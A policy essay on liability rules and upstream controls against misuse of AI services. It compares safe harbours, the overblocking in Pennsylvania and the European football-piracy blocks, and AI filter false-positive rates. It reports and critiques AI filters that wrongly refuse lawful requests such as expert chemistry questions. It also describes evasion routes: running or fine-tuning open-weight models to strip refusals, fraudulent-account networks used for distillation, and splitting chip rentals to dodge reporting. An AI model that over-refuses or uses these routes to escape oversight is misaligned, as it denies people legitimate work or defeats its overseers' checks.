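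Most duties for system providers and deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the justice system. EU lawmakers have delayed these duties until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company that sells a general-purpose system can't avoid them just by adding a disclaimer if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

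A coding assistant will often fall outside the high-risk categories, so European rules against its misuse apply mainly to the model provider. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act pays fairly little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code of Practice requires extensive precautions. They see good reasons for placing some safeguards with model providers, since one change to a model can replace similar work by every company that uses it. But they note that providers cannot foresee every risk that arises once another company connects the model to its own tools and data.

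*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) finds further gaps, including possible loopholes for open-source models and for companies that modify existing ones. The Act also doesn't specify whom a victim can sue for damages. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the harm. But it compensates people, not companies, so it wouldn't cover the business whose server the criminal attacked.

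### Why liability can make refusal the safest choice

A model provider that risks paying for misuse must weigh that risk against its profit. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests for attack code from unverified customers. Of these, 999 are lawful, and answering each one creates $100 of value for the customer and the people the customer protects. The remaining request comes from a criminal who will use the code to cause $50,000 of damage. The provider earns $1 of profit per request.

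Answering everyone would create $99,900 of value and cause $50,000 of harm, leaving society $49,900 better off. But a provider that had to pay for the harm would earn $1,000 and owe $50,000, so it would do better to refuse everyone.

Now suppose the provider can check each customer for 50 cents, and that the checks stop nine criminals in ten without blocking any honest customers. The average harm falls to $5,000, and the checks cost $500 in total. The table compares the provider's choices under three rules. With a safe harbour, the provider pays nothing for misuse if it ran the checks, but pays in full if it didn't.

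| Choice | Gain to society | Provider's profit without liability | Provider's profit with full liability | Provider's profit with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | $49,900 | $1,000 | −$49,000 | −$49,000 |
| Check, then answer | $94,400 | $500 | −$4,500 | $500 |
| Refuse everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The provider skips the checks to save $500 if it has no liability. Under full liability, it refuses everyone, because it bears all the harm but receives only 1% of the benefit. This imbalance is behind Volokh's warning about making companies responsible for their customers. Only the safe harbour makes the most useful choice the most profitable one for the provider.

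The usual economic reply is that the provider could raise its price. Under full liability, it could check customers and break even by charging $4.50 more per request, which someone who gains $100 should be willing to pay. That may work for a security firm, but it works less well when most of the benefit goes to other people, as when a volunteer tests free software that thousands of companies use. A competitor that the courts can't reach could also keep charging the old price.

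The result depends on how accurate the checks are. In this example, they would be better for society than answering everyone as long as they blocked less than about 45% of lawful requests. If the average crime caused $5 million of damage, answering everyone would do far more harm than good. Even with the checks, the average loss would be $500,000, so refusing everyone would be right. This supports much stricter rules for help with biological weapons than for help with ordinary attack code.

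A fine for wrongly refusing lawful customers could correct some of the imbalance. If the fine were $5 per lawful request refused, a provider that refused everyone would pay $4,995, slightly more than it would lose by checking customers under full liability. But the provider would lose money either way and might therefore stop selling coding help, so a safe harbour seems the better remedy.

### Notices and safe harbours

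A notice-based duty requires a company to act only after someone reports a specific problem. The company avoids most of the expense of searching for misuse, and if the notice identifies one account, it doesn't have to punish anyone else. In a San Francisco case, a woman told OpenAI that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI said it suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. A judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

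The disagreement shows why a notice system needs a dated record of complaints and a deadline for answering them. It also needs protection against false reports, because a stalker could report his victim. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required many online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith but gives the person who posted them no formal way to object, so a platform in doubt has good reason to delete them.

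Notices work best when outsiders can see the misuse. MarkMonitor could detect illegal copying because file-sharing users exposed their internet addresses to one another. Nobody outside the supply chain can see a private request to a coding assistant, and a company that finds attack code on its server usually can't tell which model wrote it. The AI provider may not get a useful notice until months later, when the police seize the criminal's computer. A rule that required providers to act only after a notice would do a lot to curb nudify websites but little to curb attack code.

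For hidden misuse, a safe harbour could depend on precautions taken in advance, with each company required to do only what its position allows. A model provider might have to verify customers who want attack code, filter other customers' requests, keep records for a fixed period and answer complaints about wrongful refusals. A deployer might only have to verify its subscribers and respond when the provider reports one of them. A cloud provider that rents out machines might only have to identify its largest customers and act on specific notices about the rest.

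A safe harbour for AI companies has to be neither too generous nor too limited. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes this difficulty in a proposal for corporate gatekeepers, where granting immunity could weaken existing deterrents but withholding it might just add another burden. If the conditions were easy, an AI company could meet them and still ignore obvious crimes, so the safe harbour should not protect a company that knows about a particular misuse and does nothing. The safe harbour would also leave some victims without compensation, including those harmed by the one criminal in ten who passes the checks.

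A safe harbour gives companies a reason to take precautions only if they would be liable without it. Sotomayor raised this objection to *Cox*, and it applies to the White House's recommendation too. If Congress freed developers from all liability for third-party misuse, it would have to directly require any checks it wanted, as the FCC does with telephone companies.

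## How much lawful use do upstream controls block?

In 2002 and 2003, internet providers blocked more than a million lawful websites while trying to keep people in Pennsylvania from reaching fewer than 400 pages of child pornography. The lawful sites shared a network address with a page that the state had correctly identified as illegal, and the providers could not easily block one without the other.

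Upstream controls can block lawful use in two ways. A company can misjudge what a customer is doing, or it can judge correctly but have no way to stop the misuse without also blocking lawful use. The evidence from the internet is mostly about the second problem, and the evidence from AI is mostly about the first.

### Pennsylvania's website blocks

A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet service providers to block child pornography within five days of an official notice, even if another company hosted it. Penalties included fines of up to $30,000 and up to seven years in prison. The attorney general's office obtained only one of the court orders the law provided for. In other cases it sent informal notices, about 470 in total, which covered about 376 web addresses.

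The companies had four ways to comply.

| Method | What customers could no longer reach | How practical it was |
|---|---|---|
| Block the numeric (IP) address | Every site at that address | Cheap, and it worked for all customers |
| Block the domain name | Every page under that name | Easy for some companies, but some customers' computers bypassed it |
| Block the exact web address | Only the illegal page | No company could do it across its whole network |
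| Ask the host to remove the page | Only the illegal page | Usually worked, but a host could refuse |

Most of the damage came from the first method, blocking by IP address. A hosting company can put thousands of websites on one server with a single IP address, and the server reads the full web address in each request to find the right site. The access company needs only the IP address to deliver the request, so if it blocks that address, its customers can't reach any of the sites there. In October 2003, at least half of all domain names shared an IP address with 50 or more others.

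Laura Blain ran websites for a community centre and a charter school in rural Pennsylvania. In July 2003 her internet provider, Epix, blocked an IP address that her sites shared with more than 15,000 others. Nobody told her, so she and her hosting company spent days looking for a technical fault. She paid another company to host the school's site because the school couldn't wait.

In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), federal judge DuBois estimated that internet providers had blocked about 1,190,000 innocent sites, or roughly 3,200 for each targeted page. The estimate excludes 500,000 or more sites at Terra.es, a Spanish host whose domain Verizon had blocked. Two IP addresses, both belonging to large hosting services, account for more than 670,000 of the 1,190,000 sites, so most blocking notices probably affected far fewer sites than the average suggests. Each block affected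 only the customers of the company that imposed it.

The state blamed the companies for choosing such crude methods. The judge answered that a reasonable company facing prosecution would choose them. Precise blocking would have required expensive new equipment, and a company that relied on a host to remove a page could be prosecuted if the host put it back. He struck the law down because it suppressed far more lawful speech than necessary and the state had no evidence that it had reduced child abuse. He also objected that the law let a judge order a block after hearing only the state's side.

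The attorney general's office had a better method. It contacted large hosting services directly in more than 70 cases, and they removed the illegal material every time without affecting any other site. In AI, the closest equivalent is a deployer suspending one user, while a model provider closing the deployer's whole account is more like Epix.

### Football piracy in Italy and Spain

Shared addresses still cause the same problem, and some blocks now take effect within minutes. Since February 2024, copyright holders in Italy have been able to report an IP address or domain name through a platform called Piracy Shield. Internet providers must block it within 30 minutes, and neither they nor the communications regulator, AGCOM, checks the claim first. That same month, blocking one address at Cloudflare, a content delivery company, made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October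 2024, another block cut off access to Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

In *90th Minute* (2025), Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues published the first measurements of the damage. AGCOM doesn't publish its block list, so they used one that somebody had leaked online and described as random data. They checked it against two websites that show whether an address is on the list, and confirmed 10,918 blocked IP addresses. About 99% were still blocked in June 2025.

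The researchers then searched 262 million domain names and 1.8 billion more-specific web names for any that depended on the blocked resources. Their slides, hosted by the internet standards body IETF, report 7,114 affected names, of which only 1,931 responded when the researchers tried to connect. They classified 617 of these as related to streaming and 510, nearly half of those they could classify, as unrelated. They designed the study to give a lower limit.

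Some of these sites may have been blocked because a pirate previously used their IP address. Hosting companies reuse addresses, and APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains that a nearly permanent block can later affect an unrelated business that receives the same address. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but only if they know about it.

Spain's blocks are shorter but cover much more. A Barcelona court authorized them in December 2024 at the request of the football league LALIGA, and internet providers have applied them during matches since February 2025. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, studied the blocks from January to June 2026. Its report, *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, uses connection tests that volunteers ran in Spain.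 It counts an IP address as blocked in a given hour if more than 90% of the volunteers' attempts to reach it failed while almost all attempts from a computer in Frankfurt succeeded.

OONI then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used those addresses. About 554,500 of them, or 6%, were affected at some point. During most matches, blocking only 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. Cloudflare served 90% of the domains affected over the whole period. The affected sites included several run by Amnesty International, as well as those of the Australian Senate and an Italian court. These totals are partly estimates, because OONI began its own look-ups only in May and had to apply the results to earlier matches.

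In 2023, the European Union's intellectual property office published a paper recommending that such blocks last only for the live event and exempt addresses known to serve many sites. The Spanish companies mostly followed the first recommendation but clearly not the second. In February 2026, LALIGA and its broadcasting partner Telefónica also obtained orders against the VPN companies NordVPN and Proton VPN, whose services let users get around the blocks. The orders concern 16 websites but apply to those sites' IP addresses, so they could also affect other sites that share those addresses.

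Blocking by IP address can be more precise than this. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined lists of addresses involved in attacks and similar abuse, and found that fewer than 10% of them hosted more than 100 domains. A University of Padua study, reported in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests*, also suggests that the Italian scheme may be reducing illegal streaming. Exempting a small number of heavily shared addresses would have avoided most of the damage in Spain. But pirates could then move to the exempt addresses, which would return the blocking decision to Cloudflare and the other companies that serve the sites.

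### Why intermediaries block too much

*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) explains why an intermediary tends to block more than the law requires. Kreimer, a law professor, was also one of the lawyers who brought the Pennsylvania case, according to Center for Democracy & Technology's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Proposed Findings of Fact* (2004), so he is not a neutral observer of it.

Companies block some lawful material by mistake. An access company might take a family photo album for child pornography, and it has none of the procedures that help courts avoid such errors. But Kreimer thinks companies also overblock deliberately, because distinguishing lawful from unlawful material costs money and one more customer brings in very little. Hiring a lawyer to defend a small website almost always costs more than dropping it. A company further up the chain, which doesn't deal with the speaker directly,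 gains even less from what the speaker says.

Customers then become cautious too. Those who depend on a strict company will avoid anything that might get them cut off, unless a more permissive company is easy to find. In AI, a small app developer might forbid all questions about network security because it fears losing its model provider.

The Pennsylvania record mostly supports Kreimer. Comcast blocked IP addresses in response to 125 of its 126 notices. AOL and Comcast also left their blocks in place even though 45 of the targeted sites no longer existed. But some companies resisted. WorldCom insisted on a court order, and AOL twice told the attorney general's office that complying would block hundreds of thousands of innocent sites, after which the office didn't require it.

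Kreimer's argument about revenue also depends on the customer's size. A cloud provider has little reason to defend a startup that pays $50 a month but a strong reason to keep an AI developer that spends billions. Overblocking by cloud providers would therefore probably fall mainly on small customers.

### How often AI filters refuse

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version, run in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, would have refused 0.05% of them. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for an earlier system.

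The new version checks traffic in two steps. The first check uses very little compute and sends the requests that look suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more careful check, which clears nearly all of them. If the system had refused everything the first check flagged, it would have blocked that entire 5.5%.

The 0.05% includes any real attempts to get help with weapons, so the rate of wrongful refusals may have been lower. But the figure covers only this filter. It leaves out requests that Claude itself declines and any blocked by Anthropic's separate filters for other kinds of misuse.

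An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to the refusal rate for the people most likely to be affected, because most users never ask about dangerous chemicals. Anthropic tested an earlier system on harmless chemistry questions from two standard exams for AI models. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, which covers school and college subjects, but 26% of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions written by experts. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to fool.

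If each question had the same independent chance of refusal, a chemist who asked ten questions like those in GPQA would have a 95% chance of at least one refusal, compared with 14% for ten questions like those in MMLU. The 2026 system is much better on average, but Cunningham and colleagues don't give a separate rate for chemists. They report that the type of low-compute check they use flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with.

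These errors become more serious if a provider uses flags to decide whom to ban. Suppose an app sends a million requests a month, all legitimate, and the provider's filter flags 0.05% of them, or about 500. A criminal with a new account may have only three flags. A provider that closed accounts after a fixed number of flags would ban its largest honest customers first. It would do better to consider flags in light of the account's total traffic and the customer's line of work.

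### An illustrative example

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate filter produces mostly false positives. As an invented example, suppose a model provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it flags 95 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose a deployer's filter also catches 95 malicious requests but, because the deployer knows its users, wrongly flags only a tenth as many harmless ones, or about 100.

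| | Model provider | Deployer that knows its users |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Malicious requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Innocent requests stopped | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Share of stopped requests that are malicious | About 9% | About 49% |

The provider's filter lets through 99.9% of innocent requests, yet about ten of every eleven requests it blocks are innocent. The deployer's extra knowledge raises the share of blocks that are correct from about one in eleven to about half.

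The result also depends on who uses the service. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, the provider's filter would block 9,500 of them and about 990 innocent ones, so roughly nine in ten blocked requests would be malicious. A filter that works well on a service popular with criminals can therefore perform badly on a general one. A nudify site exists for misuse, so a filter there would block hardly any innocent requests.

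### From one refused answer to a whole company

Overblocking can grow even if nobody accuses the wrong person. Suppose the million requests come from 50 apps, with 200 users per app who each make 100 requests. Ten of the users are criminals, each on a different app, and the companies correctly identify all ten.

If the apps suspend those ten people, no innocent user loses access. If the model provider closes the ten apps' accounts, 1,990 innocent users lose access too. If the cloud provider drops the model provider, the number rises to 9,990. The companies have the same information in all three cases, but those further upstream cut off more people.

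Wrongful blocks also tend to do more harm to each person or company affected when the control sits further upstream. Someone who gets a wrongful refusal can rephrase the question or try another model, which may take a few minutes. A wrongly banned user can lose saved work and a tool they rely on every day. A deployer that loses access to its model may have to rebuild its product while customers leave, as some of Windsurf's did after Anthropic restricted its access. A model provider that loses its cloud service has to find many chips elsewhere, and few companies can supply that many.

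Mistakes should be rarer upstream, though. A cloud provider has only a few customers of that size and can spend weeks investigating one of them, which a model provider can't do for every suspicious request. A wrongful cut-off does more harm upstream, which is a reason to require a slower and more careful decision.

### When a high error rate may be worth bearing

The usual reply is that some harms are so large that preventing even one would justify a great many mistakes. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests, its weapons filter refuses 0.05% of them, or 500,000, and every refusal is a mistake that costs someone $100. The total cost is $50 million, so the filter is worth having if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing an attack that would do $10 billion of damage.

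If each crime committed with ordinary attack code does $50,000 of damage, the same filter would have to prevent 1,000 of them to cover its cost. So the reply is convincing for a narrow weapons filter like Anthropic's, but it doesn't justify similar error rates in filters on phishing or software flaws.

Even for weapons, $100 may understate the harm of some refusals. A blocked researcher could be working on a vaccine, and a long delay might lead to deaths. Verified access for biologists reduces this harm without removing the filter for everyone else.

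The filter must also prevent the attack. Pennsylvania's law targeted an extremely serious crime, but it failed partly because the state couldn't show that blocking websites had protected any children. The size of a possible disaster can justify refusing many individual answers without justifying closing whole apps. If a filter can stop the dangerous request, closing the app adds little protection unless its operator is helping the attacker or can't control its users.

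## How far can determined misusers get round the controls?

A refusal prevents an attack only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. A criminal refused by one coding assistant can switch to another, open an account under a false name, or run an open-weight model that no company supervises. A company or government that can't legally buy advanced chips can rent them abroad, divide its work among several cloud providers, or buy smuggled ones. These routes get around different layers of control and require very different amounts of money, skill and time.

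### Open-weight models

Someone who privately runs an open-weight model escapes oversight by both the model provider and the deployer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer monitor everyone who uses it, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Users can often reverse the model's refusal training too. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models barely hindered its own tests for dangerous abilities.

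How much a criminal loses by using an open-weight model depends on how far it trails the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open model's lag from the date a closed model first matched its score on a general index. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

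Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months for early 2026, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. AISI measured a gap of 4–7 months in hacking skill in July 2026, down from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

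Models with similar general ability can differ greatly in a particular skill. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never produced an attack that let the attacker run code of their choice, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

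Such gaps can close quickly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The two tests used different models and targets, so they don't measure progress directly. But the criminal in the running example also wants to exploit a known flaw, and may not need a closed model to do it.

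Developers can act before users download a model's weights. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the company measured how well the model could write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability. This may last longer than a trained refusal, because a user has to teach the model a skill rather than just remove the refusal. Someone with suitable data and enough chips could still try to do that.

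### What it takes to run one

The largest open models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and AMD (2026) needed eight of its data-centre chips to run one copy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a full service, according to SemiAnalysis.

But a criminal can rent the smaller setup. In November 2026 Spheron, which rents out chips, advertised a machine large enough for Kimi K3 at about $54 an hour, or roughly $9,000 a week. That price would deter most teenagers but not a profitable criminal gang. A customer renting eight chips would not stand out to a cloud provider either. The hardware needed for a given level of capability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match the best closed models within a year.

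People who can't run a model themselves can pay a company to host it, often very cheaply. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hosting is the cheapest way to use an open model, but it is less private than running the model oneself because the host can read the requests. The host can also filter requests and close the account.

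### False accounts and stolen access

False accounts mainly defeat identity checks and bans. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they trained their own models on these exchanges to copy Claude's abilities, a method called distillation. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a business.

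The developers reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so to stop such a network the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together.

Anthropic competes with the accused companies and favours tighter controls on chip exports, so it isn't a neutral source. None of the three companies had publicly answered the allegations when TechInformed reported on them. If Anthropic is right, though, false accounts can also weaken controls on people who never open one, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights. It is unclear how much these models gained from Claude.

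A false name doesn't remove the filters, because the provider still checks each request. A stolen account can be worse, because a thief who takes over the security firm's approved account may also get its permission to request attack code, at least until somebody notices. Vetting therefore makes some accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic found that people most often exploited security research programmes, educational accounts and startups to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened verification for all three. Its figures cover fraudulent accounts but include no total for stolen ones.

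### Rented, divided and smuggled computing power

Companies can get round a ban on chip sales by renting chips abroad. In a letter urging the Senate to close this gap, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and three other signatories cite press reports about two Chinese companies (ARI, 2026). Tencent reportedly got access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company, and iFlytek, which is under US sanctions, also rented chips that it could not buy. The Tencent deal involved about 20 times as many chips as the licensing threshold in the November 2026 export rule, even if each Blackwell chip is counted as only one older H100.

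Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Private companies needn't publish such documents, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total.

Customers can avoid controls that depend on size by dividing work among cloud providers. If a reporting rule starts at 1,000 chips, a customer who rents 600 from each of two providers goes unreported unless someone combines the providers' records. Ansari points out that many small groups of machines answering requests could together rival one large installation. Training is harder to divide because the machines must exchange more data, but newer methods reduce that need.

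Smuggling weakens chip controls more than renting does, because no cloud provider can cut off someone who has the chips in their own building. Only a control built into the chip could restrict their use, and most such controls are years away. The scale of smuggling is also harder to establish than that of renting, because smugglers try to avoid leaving contracts that could be traced.

The criminal with one software flaw has no use for 15,000 chips. These routes matter to large developers and governments, and they affect him only if someone later uses the chips to train a model and publishes its weights.

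### Which adversaries the controls can stop

How far misusers can get round the controls depends on who they are, as Ansari's analysis of the 20 mechanisms for governing AI use confirms. Ansari rated each mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against 12 types of adversary. These combine three levels of capability, from casual misusers to states, with four roles: the developer of a model, the deployer, the user and the fine-tuner, who changes a finished model with further training.

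| Adversary | Adequate mechanisms at low capability | At medium capability | At high capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | None |

Against a deployer with a state's resources, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three offer partial protection: rate limits, signed records of an AI agent's actions, and proof that a model ran in a secure part of a chip. Most of the 17 fail because they rely on the company that runs the model to apply filters and report honestly, and a state can run the model on its own machines without doing either.

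Fine-tuning removes safeguards that are part of the model, such as its tendency to refuse requests. It doesn't remove a separate filter, a limit on each account or the provider's power to suspend a customer. Rules in the software around the model, such as which tools an AI agent may use, also stay in place unless the fine-tuner controls that software. A customer who fine-tunes a model on a provider's platform therefore still faces several controls, while someone who does it on a private machine faces none.

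These ratings are judgements, not results of attacks on real systems. They cover the services of large commercial suppliers, and Ansari treats privately run models as a gap in that coverage.

### Do open weights make chokepoints obsolete?

Ansari cites Alexander's argument that strong open-weight models make controls on computing power "partly obsolete", because people no longer need a few large clouds to run these models. Nobody can recall published weights, and within months an open model can do most of what today's best closed model does. After that, a refusal at the API mainly inconveniences honest customers. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark likewise warns of a shrinking gap between "the controllable frontier" and a "lawless openly diffused frontier".

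Misusers who can't run a large model themselves can use a service that somebody else runs. A person who uploads a classmate's photo to a nudify website doesn't need to know which model the site runs or where. The argument that most misusers lack the skill to run a large model doesn't cover these cases. Ansari's ratings support controls against unskilled users, but they don't show how many misusers are unskilled.

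Delay is a better reason to keep the controls. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help. Six months may be plenty for a software company to fix a flaw, but the fix doesn't protect a hospital that never installs it. Delay also protects only against abilities that open models still lack. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

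The point about data centres is stronger for training models than for running them. A gang can rent eight chips to run a finished model, but a developer needs thousands to train a leading one. Controls on chips may therefore affect when the next open model appears, but they can't withdraw models already released. Gomes, whom Ansari also cites, argues that restricting open models without governing the hardware just moves the risk elsewhere.

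"Partly obsolete" is a fair description of API controls. They still limit misuse of the newest abilities and stop people who won't go to much trouble, but they do little about anything an open model already does well. Review before release therefore matters more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that, as of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models left out open ones. Restricting releases would also hurt lawful users. The same article describes, for example, how the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

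### Changing apps

Deployer controls are even easier to avoid when a misuser wants something that many apps offer. If one writing app closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can open another elsewhere in minutes, with no special hardware and no loss of quality if both apps use the same model. One careful deployer can keep fraud off its own service without reducing the total amount. The availability of open weights is therefore not enough reason to reject upstream controls, because misusers can get round deployer controls too.

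A deployer can do more to stop misuse when it controls something the misuser can't find elsewhere. A thief who wants a bank's chatbot to reveal a customer's balance or make a payment can't switch to another chatbot, which may be equally capable but has no access to the account. The same is true of a hospital's system with patient records. But when someone wants attack code or fake nudes, one deployer's refusal works only if other apps, or the model provider behind them, also refuse.

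### Stopping misuse or moving it

When a provider bans accounts, some of the people behind them give up, but others move to another service (displacement). Banning 1,000 accounts therefore doesn't necessarily prevent 1,000 crimes. Anthropic noted that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms, though it didn't say how many had moved there because of a ban.

A control can reduce crime even if it displaces most misusers to another model, because that model may work less well. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed model and 50 of them succeed. After the provider blocks them, 30 give up and 70 move to a weaker open model, with which 14 succeed. Successful crimes have fallen by 72%. If the open model were just as good, 35 would succeed, a fall of only 30%.

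Researchers would need data from outside the provider that imposed the control to tell these cases apart. Providers could report how often people banned by one company reappear at another, without exposing honest customers. These reports would miss anyone who switched to a private model. Police could help fill that gap by recording which AI tools they find on seized computers.

Counts of harm to victims would be even more useful. If one provider tightened its rules for attack code in March and its competitors did not, researchers could compare suspicious requests at all of them, and reported break-ins, before and after the change. If requests fell at the first provider and rose by the same amount at the others, that would suggest misusers had switched providers. A fall in break-ins would be better evidence that the rules had prevented harm, unless something else, such as a major security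 update, explained it. Robocall complaints fell far more than robocalls did, which shows the danger of relying on a single measure.

Displacement can also make crimes harder to solve. A criminal who uses a closed model may leave a name, a payment and a record of requests with the provider. If the provider's model refuses and he switches to one on his own machine, he may get worse code, but investigators lose that evidence.

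## Who has the authority to decide what is refused?

A customer can lose an AI service because a law requires it, because the company has decided not to serve them, or because an official has pressured the company. The error message may look the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in who made the rule, whether customers can read it, whether they learn why the company refused them, and whether anyone independent can reverse the decision.

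| Source of authority | Who makes the rule? | Can customers read it? | Do they learn the reason? | Who can reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | A legislature, or an agency acting under its laws | Usually | Usually, at the latest in court | A court |
| Company policy | The company | Usually, in general terms | If the company chooses to tell them | Usually only the company |
| Informal pressure | An official who never makes a formal decision | No | Rarely | A court, if the customer can prove the pressure |

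These answers are typical, but a particular law can be worse. Under the Wire Act, for instance, police can have a telephone line cut off by sending a notice, before any judge has reviewed the notice.

### Cloudflare's three terminations

Cloudflare, a content delivery company, protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic to knock them offline. A site with many enemies can't easily do without this protection. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, has publicly explained three decisions to drop notorious sites, and he had misgivings about all three.

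In August 2017, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, ended service for the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site whose operators had claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their views. He relied on contract terms that let the company drop any customer at its sole discretion. He told employees that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet, and that nobody should have that power.

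Two years later Prince dropped 8chan, a message board where a gunman had posted a manifesto before killing 23 people in El Paso, Texas. His reason was that 8chan was deliberately lawless. He also admitted that the Daily Stormer had quickly found another supplier and come back online.

In a policy published on August 31, 2022, Cloudflare treated the two terminations as mistakes to avoid repeating. It compared its security services to a telephone line, which a phone company doesn't disconnect when a subscriber says something racist. It also reported that after the terminations, more authoritarian governments had asked it to drop human rights organizations, often quoting its own justifications. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment campaigns. Cloudflare called this decision dangerous, but said that threats on the forum had become an immediate danger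 to life and that the police were not moving fast enough.

Cloudflare was unusually open about its reasons, but neither the site operators nor users who had done nothing wrong could appeal to an independent body. The Kiwi Farms case also shows how hard it is for a company to keep a promise to stay out of such decisions. Cloudflare faced the same demands each time because everyone knew it could act.

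### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on September 25 that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity.

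Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's data. Its reviewers used the company's own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft could see where the data was and how much there was, but journalists had to tell it what the data was for. The refusal had limited effect because the unit had reportedly already moved the recordings elsewhere, within days of the first article.

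The US government has since tried to prevent suppliers from doing this to its own forces. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that bars vendors from disabling AI systems the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### Should infrastructure companies make these choices?

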